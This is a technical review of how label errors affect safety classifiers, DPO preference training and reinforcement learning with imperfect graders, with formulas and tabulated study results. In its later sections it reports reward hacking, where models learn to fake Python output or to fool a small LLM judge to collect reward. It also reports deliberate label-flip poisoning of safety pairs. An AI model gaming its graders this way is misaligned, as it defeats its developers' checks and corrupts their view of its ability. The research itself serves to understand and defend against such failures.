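Researchers can estimate both error rates from the noisy labels alone, but only under certain conditions. A certainly benign item gets a harmful label with probability $b$ and a certainly harmful one with probability $1-a$, so the lowest and highest probabilities that a model learns give both rates. For the lenient labeller, those probabilities would be 0.02 and 0.70, which means $b = 0.02$ and $a = 0.30$.

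Blanchard and colleagues show that this kind of estimate needs two assumptions. The first is that $J$ is positive. Without this assumption, the data would fit equally well if "harmful" and "acceptable" swapped meanings. The second is, roughly, that each class has some unmistakable examples. The second assumption seems reasonable for a broad collection of text, but less so for a dataset of only borderline requests.

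### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that the model's learned probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the items it gives a 40% chance of a harmful label, 40% have one. A large network can violate this assumption by memorising its training labels, including the mistakes. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that such networks can fit even random labels. Models that are too simple can also fail. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan recount a proof by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that some standard training methods for linear classifiers can end up little better than guessing, even with symmetric noise.

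A chatbot may also apply no cut-off. If it learned to refuse items labelled harmful and answer the rest, and sampled its responses in proportion to the learned probabilities, it would reproduce the labeller's error rates. After training on the lenient labels, it would comply with 30% of unmistakably harmful requests, whereas a classifier with a cut-off of 0.71 would block them all.

The calculation's other assumption, that errors within each class don't depend on content, is less realistic. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, note that it often fails because difficult items are mislabelled more often. The formula still holds for one kind of content if $a$ and $b$ are the error rates for that kind. But each kind then has its own cut-off, and a correction based on average error rates can be wrong for every kind.

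Suppose unsafe financial advice makes up a tenth of harmful items, and a labeller misses all of it, catches every other harmful item and wrongly flags 2% of benign items on every topic. The model learns that all financial advice is acceptable, while its cut-off on other topics is 0.49. Averaging across topics hides this failure, because the missed-harm rate is only 10%, the net signal is 0.88 and the predicted cut-off is 0.55. The standard correction would lower the cut-off for learned probabilities to 0.46, but the model would still miss all unsafe financial advice, because no financial item has more than a 2% chance of being labelled harmful.

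Some uneven errors do less damage. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that the cut-off of one half stays correct even if error rates vary widely by content, provided that missed harm and false alarms are equally likely within each kind of content and both rates are below 50%. A labeller who mislabels 40% of both harmful and harmless items when they are hard, and 1% of both when they are easy, causes no bias. The result no longer holds if, for some kind of content, one type of error is more likely than the other or errors outnumber correct labels.

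In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on artificial data with up to ten classes to test how the location of label errors affects accuracy. When errors depended only on an item's class, accuracy held up until at least half the labels were wrong. When errors fell mainly on clear-cut items, far from the boundary between classes, accuracy dropped significantly with 10–20% of labels wrong.

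Zhou and colleagues designed loss functions that tolerate label noise without knowing its rates, as long as the correct label is the most likely one for every item. They support this assumption by citing noise rates of 8% to 38.5% in real datasets, but those are averages, and the financial-advice labeller would also pass a test based on averages. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly found that code graders gave a net positive signal overall, although their wrongly granted rewards clustered on predictable tasks.

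## Preference training when some pairs are reversed

The cut-off calculation treats the model as a classifier, but many chatbots learn from preference pairs. A few lines of algebra show how label errors affect this kind of training. The flip rate, ε, is the share of pairs whose label favours the worse answer.

### What flips do to the DPO loss

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training began, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, it works with a scaled margin:

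$$h = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same for the reference model, so $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. The margin starts at 0 because the two models begin identical, and it rises as training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

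The loss on a correctly labelled pair is $-\log\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. Its slope pushes the margin up with a force of $\sigma(-h)$, which is 0.5 at the start and fades as the margin grows. A reversed pair pushes the margin down with a force of $\sigma(h)$. Averaged over both kinds, and using the fact that $\sigma(h)+\sigma(-h)=1$, the net push is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-h) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(h) = \sigma(-h) - \varepsilon$$

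At the start this equals $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, so learning begins at a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of full strength. That fraction is the net signal $J$ with both error rates equal to ε. The push reaches zero when $\sigma(-h)=\varepsilon$, which happens at

$$h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With clean labels there is no such stopping point, and the margin can keep growing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same result for noisy labels in terms of probability. The model's estimated chance that the better answer is better settles at $1-\varepsilon$, however long training lasts.

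Flips also increase the amount of data training needs. Over $N$ pairs, the net push towards the better answers grows in proportion to $N(1-2\varepsilon)$, while the random variation grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. Keeping their ratio the same as it would be without flips takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs.

| Flip rate | Initial strength of learning | Margin where learning stops | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
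|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | none | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 0.20 | 100 times |

The last column is a rule of thumb and is steeper than van Rooyen and Williamson's worst-case bounds, which gave five to nine times at 40%.

How much the stopping margins restrict training depends on $\beta$. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 lets the odds of the better answer over the worse one rise to about a million times their original value. At 40% flips, the limit is still 58 times. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the limits in the same two cases are only 16 times and 2.25 times. When $\beta$ is small, too little signal will probably harm training before these limits do.

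All of this holds even if an annotator leans towards the first or the second answer. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the resulting errors are equivalent to flipping labels at random at the average error rate. Suppose the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs, and an annotator labels all of those correctly but gets half of the others wrong. Training then behaves as though 10% of all labels had been flipped at random.

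The proof doesn't cover annotators whose errors depend on content, like the financial-advice labeller in the previous section. If they reverse 60% of the pairs on one topic, the formula gives a stopping margin of −0.41 for that topic, so the model learns to prefer the worse answer there even if the overall flip rate is very low.

### Memorising the flips

The stopping point exists because correct and reversed labels push the same margin in opposite directions. In a real dataset most prompts appear only once, so a reversed pair usually has no correctly labelled copy to offset it. Other pairs' correct labels offset it only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike.

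When 20% of the labels are reversed, the training forces balance once the model favours the better answer by a margin of 1.39 on every pair. At that point each correct pair pushes the margin up with a force of 0.2 and each reversed pair pushes it down with a force of 0.8, but there are four times as many correct pairs. The model can then reduce the loss further only by learning which pairs are reversed. A large model can do this because the text of each prompt is unique, and after enough passes through the data it can fit both the correct and the reversed labels.

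Wang and colleagues identify a weakness of the DPO loss: it gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most badly, which often include mislabelled pairs. Memorised label reversals would do little harm if they affected only the training prompts, but the model may apply them to similar requests. The algebra gives no estimate of how often that happens.

### A threshold that moves with the data

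Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse an earlier stage of training, before the model has memorised much. They assume a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. This assumption is fairly realistic because developers often stop preference training early to avoid overfitting. Their result covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin.

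Their model of the data is simple. A language model turns each prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the prompts come in two types, such as statements that a safe model should endorse and statements that it should reject. The vectors for each type cluster around their own direction. A number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the two directions are far enough apart, the theorem says that training on $N$ pairs gives a low error rate with high probability as long as

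$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

"Error" here means the share of new pairs on which the margin has the wrong sign. Below the limit it is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. That is close to zero for tight clusters and long vectors, and Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers.

The threshold in this setting therefore has no fixed value. The square-root term falls from 0.083 with 1,000 pairs to 0.011 with 100,000, which brings the limit closer to 50%. The factor in front of it is 2 when $\gamma$ = 2 and 17 when $\gamma$ = 1/8, so loose clusters lower the limit considerably. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 30% is safe for a particular dataset. It does support the rule of thumb that when good and bad answers are hard to tell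 apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors.

As the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information, the error rises almost linearly towards 50%. This rise begins at a lower flip rate when the dataset is poorly separated. Im and Li also analyse annotators who guess more often when the two answers are close, and get nearly the same result.

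Im and Li checked the theorem on artificial vectors and then on Llama-3.1-8B. For the language model, they used two of Anthropic's collections of test statements about AI behaviour, which are cleaner than HH-RLHF. The collections cover the desire to remove safety precautions and the willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. They flipped 0% to 50% of the labels in five-point steps, trained all the model's parameters for two passes over the data, and averaged ten runs at each setting.

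As predicted, accuracy on the acausal-trade statements held up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the safety-precaution statements began to decline steadily at a lower one. This difference matches how well the model separated the good and bad cases before training, when the distance between their average vectors was 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions.

Separation depends on the model as well as the data. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated both behaviours more widely and tolerated flips best. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the narrowest separation and tolerated flips worst. This is some evidence that larger models tolerate more error, but it comes from one comparison between two model generations.

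These are among the few noise experiments that test a model's attitude to safety, but they are narrow. The answers are at most six tokens long, and the test statements come from the same collection as the training statements. A model that picks the wrong option about safety precautions may not behave any differently in ordinary conversation.

### Win rates under random flips

Most other experiments measure the quality of whole answers. Gao and colleagues ran the most systematic of the early ones. They used T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They sampled pairs of answers from this model and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, whose labels they treated as correct. They then added errors to the labels and trained the small model on the pairs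 with DPO. To measure the result, they used the win rate, the share of prompts on which the large model preferred the new answer to one from before DPO.

Some runs flipped labels at random, others made errors more likely when two answers were close in quality, and others added random noise to the large model's scores before comparing them. At the same flip rate, all three kinds of error did about the same damage.

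The win rate fell much faster at high flip rates. Below 30%, raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The data rule may explain this. The dataset stayed the same size, but the amount of data needed rises by a factor of 1.8 when flips go from 10% to 20%, and ninefold when they go from 35% to 45%. Training with 45% of labels flipped still produced a win rate above 50%. The model ended up worse than it started only when the labels were fully random.

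Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. Raising $\beta$ did not help and sometimes made the damage worse, perhaps because it restrains what the model learns from correct pairs as much as from reversed ones. A higher dropout rate, which switches off more of the network at random during training, did significant harm.

Removing the pairs with the smallest quality gaps worked better. A strict filter improved results for the two kinds of error that depend on the answers' scores, although it discarded over half of the pairs. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Developers would probably see less improvement, because the filter took its confidence scores from the same large model that defined the correct labels, and they would have no such model.

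Recent papers that propose noise-tolerant methods usually report ordinary DPO as a baseline, and these baselines provide more measurements on newer models. The figures below are win rates in per cent.

| Model and data | Source | Passes | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | Nishimori and colleagues | 1 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | same | 1 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
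| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | Wang and colleagues | 3 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | same | 3 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | same | 3 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Reddit summaries | same | 3 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

Every win rate stays above 50%, in line with Gao and colleagues' results. Flipping 40% of the pairs lowers the win rate by about 5 points in the runs with one pass through the data and by 16 to 19 points in the runs with three. Memorisation would produce this difference, but the two teams also used different opponents, judges, training settings and amounts of data. Nishimori and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer, and Wang and colleagues compared it with one from the model before DPO. Nobody has varied only the number of passes in these experiments, so memorisation is still a guess.

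A win rate against a weak opponent can also hide damage from flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compares models trained on flipped labels with a DPO model trained on unflipped ones, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, so even the lower error rate reduced performance.

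Labels may contain errors even when no flips are added. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, as some estimates suggest, adding 20% random flips would bring the total to 35%, and adding 40% would bring it to 45%. The experiments would then have started on the part of the curve where damage accelerates. The modest losses in the first row are hard to reconcile with that, unless many of the supposed errors are close calls where either label is defensible.

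Wang and colleagues tested errors on close calls by flipping labels more often when a reward model gave the two answers similar scores. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rate was 68.7% at an average flip rate of 20% and 56.4% at 40%, almost the same as with random flips.

Training a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 20 answers from Qwen-3-1.7B, then compared that pick with the model's default answer. The win rate fell from 63.4% with no added flips to 43.9% with 40% added flips, so the noisy reward model's picks were generally worse than the default. When they used such reward models to train Qwen with GRPO, the win rate fell from 55.0% to 48.5%, which means reinforcement learning had become slightly harmful at a flip rate where DPO on the same dataset still helped.

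### From win rates to values

Win rates measure how good the answers are, which is closer to competence than to values. The dialogue tests above mostly concern helpfulness, with ordinary questions as prompts. The random flips also differ from the systematic errors that safety labellers make.

Accuracy on preference pairs is also a poor substitute for testing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, DPO reached almost perfect accuracy on its training pairs, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. It had learned to rank refusals higher, but they were still too unlikely for it to write them. The dataset was small and the model had a strong tendency to comply, so larger projects may not have this problem. But the result suggests that reversed labels, like correct ones,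 can fail to change behaviour.

According to *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked the stances models take during training, supervised fine-tuning largely sets those stances. Preference training on popular datasets barely moves them, because the two answers in a pair usually express similar values. With pairs built to have a wide gap in values, preference training could override what fine-tuning had established.

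This suggests that the flip rate alone is a poor guide to the risk. Reversing a pair of similar summaries can't teach a model much about values, but reversing a pair that sets a refusal against bomb-making instructions might. A dataset with both kinds of pairs could absorb many flips among the similar summaries but few among the refusal pairs.

Studies that reverse only safety labels are rare. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did so for reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety pairs. Flipping 5% of the labels at random left the models' scores on a safety test almost unchanged, at 93% and 94%. Flipping the 5% that the researchers selected as most relevant to safety cut those scores to 72% and 75%. Scores on ordinary chat stayed around 90%, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the drop in safety.

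The selected flips were deliberate sabotage, and honest annotators would rarely mislabel so many of the clearest cases. A labeller who consistently approved one kind of obvious harm could come closer to that pattern. The result fits Oyen and colleagues' finding that errors on clear-cut items do more damage than errors near the boundary. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives a reason some flips matter more than others in DPO. Reversing a pair shifts its contribution to training by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far, so an analyst can rank the pairs by potential damage before training begins.

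Tests for broad misalignment after DPO are rarer still. The most informative is in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). They wrote 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, one sound and the other plausible but harmful, and labelled the harmful answer as better in every pair, a flip rate of 100%. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a toddler's first seizure, and the favoured answer says there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

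DPO on these pairs made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prefer harmful answers much more often. Before training, it gave the harmful answer the higher per-token probability in 24.8% of test pairs across eight fields of advice, and afterwards in 67% to 71%, depending on the training topic. Qwen3-8B changed much less, from 22.5% to about 30%. Yet when Puri and Prakash asked the DPO-trained models the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment, none of the 800 answers was misaligned, which is good evidence that the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions was below about 0.4%.

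Supervised fine-tuning on the same harmful answers shifted Llama's preferences less than DPO did, to 54–56%, but produced misaligned answers more often, 1.2% to 8% of the time. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model to write harmful advice, whereas DPO trains it only to raise the harmful answer's probability relative to the sound one's. A model can lower the DPO loss by making the sound answer less likely, without becoming likely to write the harmful one.

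These results do not show that DPO is immune to reversed pairs. The training was a single pass of about 63 steps, and almost every setting had only one run. The eight questions also miss some kinds of damage, especially deception. The preference shift spread broadly, from medicine or finance to fields such as law and home safety, although it had not reached the model's open-ended answers.

Reward models were much more fragile. After training on the same 1,000 pairs, reward models built on Llama and Qwen scored the harmful answer higher in at least 87% of test pairs. The Llama model had done so in 0% before training. They lost little on a standard benchmark, where the Llama model trained on medical pairs dropped 5.3 points overall and 11 points on safety. On pairs written for the eight open questions, that model scored the misaligned answer higher 17% of the time, and the version trained on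 financial pairs did so 37% of the time, up from 0.5%.

Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown. They also tested almost no error rates between clean labels and total reversal. Finding the threshold at which values shift in preference training would require runs with 5%, 20% or 40% of safety pairs reversed, and open-ended questions to the model after each run. The published work described here does not include those runs.

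## Reinforcement learning with a grader that makes mistakes

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers to be graded, so each grading error affects what it writes next, whereas a wrong label in preference training is part of a fixed dataset.

### One training step with a faulty grader

GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, here 1 or 0, and dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. Only differences within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward.

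Suppose the grader rewards a share $a$ of bad answers (missed harm) and withholds reward from a share $b$ of good ones (false alarms). A good answer then receives an average reward of $1-b$, and a bad one receives $a$. The gap between them, $J = 1-a-b$, is the net signal. Dividing it by the spread of rewards, $\sigma$, gives $J/\sigma$.

Rad and colleagues used this to derive how training changes $p$, the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are bad:

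$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = (1-b) - Jp$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of answers that earn a reward. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice, once because the model can learn the difference between good and bad answers only from a group that contains both, and once because training moves any probability slowly when it is already close to 0 or 1.

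Everything in the equation except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above 0, bad answers die out. Grader errors then change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". If $J$ is exactly 0, the model drifts, and if $J$ is below 0, bad answers take over.

The lenient and strict labellers from the section on unequal error rates both have a $J$ of 0.68. Used as a grader, the lenient one rewards 98% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 90% of the model's answers are bad, $q$ is 0.368, $\sigma$ is 0.48 and $J/\sigma$ is 1.41. A perfect grader would give 3.33, so the model learns at 42% of full speed with the lenient grader.

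| Bad answers | Speed with lenient grader (30% missed harm, 2% false alarms) | Speed with strict grader (2% missed harm, 30% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42% | 72% |
| 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 10% | 72% | 42% |
| 1% | 42% | 15% |

Missed harm does more damage than false alarms while the model is mostly wrong, because wrongly rewarded answers outnumber the few good ones. Once the model is mostly right, false alarms do more damage, because most of the zeros then go to good answers. Safety training usually works with a model that is already mostly right. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, training with the strict grader removes the remaining bad behaviour at about a seventh of the normal speed.

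The reassuring half of the result also depends on the training setup. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the share of bad answers settles at a level above zero that depends on $J$, so noise affects the end point of training as well as its speed. Under the equation, training also can't increase the share of good answers to a prompt if the model never produces one.

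### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight answers per prompt. They ran the real unit tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Accuracy below is the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, which started at about 12.8%.

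| $J$ | Missed harm | False alarms | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear, since raising missed harm from 50% to 60% turned a slight gain into near-total collapse. Some of that collapse may have another cause. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model's answers may exceed the length limit, which earns them no reward and pushes $J$ down further.

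The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 also agree with the equation. It predicts that, at the starting accuracy, the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast from the grader with only false alarms as from the one with only missed harm. The gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points, a smaller advantage than predicted, probably because the equation ignores group size. If every problem were equally hard, nearly three-quarters of the groups of eight scored by the grader with only false alarms would contain no rewarded answer.

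Every noisy run was still behind when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested directly whether it does, training two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems and varying the number of answers per prompt. The accuracy gap caused by grader errors persisted even with much more computation.

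Tolerance also varies between models in ways that $J$ does not predict. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4.

### How much random error a larger model absorbed

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gives the most detailed measurements at moderate error rates. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests per problem and 16 answers per prompt. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to swap passes and fails on every test for all 16 answers. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, less a small penalty for answers with no code. The untrained model scored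 0.487.

| Error rate | Runs | Score late in training | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

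The loss stays within about one point up to 20% errors and reaches two points at 30%. The intervals are too wide to confirm a threshold between 30% and 40%. Even at 20% errors, the true loss could be nearly three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 problems could give different results.

The setup was forgiving in other respects. The researchers never corrupted the penalty for missing code, so that part of the training signal stayed reliable. Early answers often ran out of space, and the records do not distinguish learning to finish an answer from learning to program. Errors drawn afresh each time also tend to cancel out, whereas a grader with a consistent flaw keeps repeating the same mistake.

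Errors shared by a whole group also do unusually little damage. If all the results in a group flip, every normalised score keeps its size but changes sign. At an error rate of 10%, nine groups in ten produce the correct update and one produces its exact opposite, so the average update has 80% of its full strength.

Errors on single answers distort the comparison within the group. With 16 answers and a 10% error rate, over 80% of groups contain at least one mistake. Suppose only one of the 16 answers is good. A perfect grader gives it a score of 3.87. Independent errors reward one or two of the bad answers in a typical group, lowering the good answer's average score to 2.28, or 59% of its error-free value. A group split evenly between good and bad answers loses much less, so these errors do the most damage on prompts where either good or bad answers are rare.

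The measurements are consistent with this. With a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B finished at about 0.88 when the errors covered whole groups, and at 0.85 to 0.86 when they fell on single answers or single tests. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The same study replaced the unit tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one approved more incorrect ones. The trained model may have learned to write code that fooled the smaller judge, but there was only one run per judge, and the researchers did not identify any particular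 trick.

### Which kind of error costs more

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also tests 25 combinations of missed-harm and false-alarm rates, each between 5% and 50%, but the results cannot show which kind of error is worse. For each group of answers, the researchers turned all passes into fails with probability $b$ and, independently, all fails into passes with probability $a$. If only one of these changes happens, whichever it is, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the group's results reverse.

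| Effect on the group | Probability |
|---|---|
| Intact | $(1-a)(1-b)$ |
| Reversed | $ab$ |
| Erased | $a+b-2ab$ |

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves all three probabilities unchanged. With rates of 50% and 5%, for example, 47.5% of groups stay intact, 2.5% reverse and 50% lose their signal, whichever error has the higher rate. The results still differ, but in no consistent direction, so the differences are probably due to chance. The run with more missed harm did worse when the lower rate was 5% (0.878 against 0.896) but better when it was 15% (0.886 against 0.860).

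Real graders make the two errors at very different rates. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) treats the errors separately. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that paper, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard maths test and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Those rates give a $J$ of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

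Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward $r$ with $(r-a)/J$, which averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. With the language model's error rates, a pass becomes +1.32 and a fail −0.67. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation, where it acts much like a change in the learning rate. The forward correction needs only the false-alarm rate, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking some of the answers the rules rejected.

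Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and that the forward correction stays stable under heavier noise. Its largest reported gain, from 20.4% to 31.2% average accuracy, came when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real graders, the gain over rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Uncorrected errors also hurt performance outside the task. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions dropped from 73.9 to 43.9 after noisy maths training. This is a loss of competence, not evidence about values, but a developer who tested only maths would have missed it.

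### Can a model learn from wrong rewards?

Some experiments appear to show that rewards hardly need to be right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with different kinds of reward. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for matching an incorrect answer key, 21.4 with random rewards, and 13.8 with rewards for the right format alone.

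"Spurious Rewards" attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model. Clipping slightly favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, which helps it with maths. Training on spurious rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which lacked a similarly useful habit, often gained nothing.

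Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the result for incorrect answer keys. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, they removed 16.4% of the dataset.

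After training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The gap grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, with no obvious threshold. Training with random integers as the answer key was far worse and left the model less accurate than before training.

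Nine points is still a small loss for a completely wrong answer key. On each of these problems, the grader never rewards the right answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one, so $J$ is negative and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts decline. Yet the model did better than before training when it had one attempt per problem. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that it had mostly learned to format its answers correctly. With several attempts per problem, it did worse than before training.

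Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, found errors in 62% of them, and corrected those. Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Qwen may have already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect to how random rewards change the randomness of the model's output, and notes that others have found contamination in only some of the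 test sets.

Other models besides Qwen are affected. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a version of OLMo-2 went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy after training on coin-toss rewards, even though each training problem was just a string of random tokens below an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards contained no information about maths, so the model must already have had the ability. A rising score under a bad grader is therefore weak evidence that the grader was good enough. This is a particular worry in this field because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

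### When the model finds the grader's mistakes

The equation assumes that the error rates are fixed and that the grader is equally likely to misjudge any bad answer. A real grader tends to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of answers, and a model that happens to produce a bad answer the grader rewards will produce more like it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect grader. Moderate random grading errors only slowed their learning. The researchers then made the grader reward every correct answer, plus any answer containing a particular word.

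When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and still did mostly sound arithmetic. Every answer then earned a reward, so learning stalled. When the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code that never ran and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

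The average $J$ could not have predicted this collapse. The grader rewarded every correct answer, so its false-alarm rate was zero, $J$ could not fall below 0, and the equation predicted that training would at worst stall. That prediction failed because the model can always produce the word but not always a correct sum. Writing code earned a reward every time, while careful arithmetic earned one only when the result was right, so training favoured the code.

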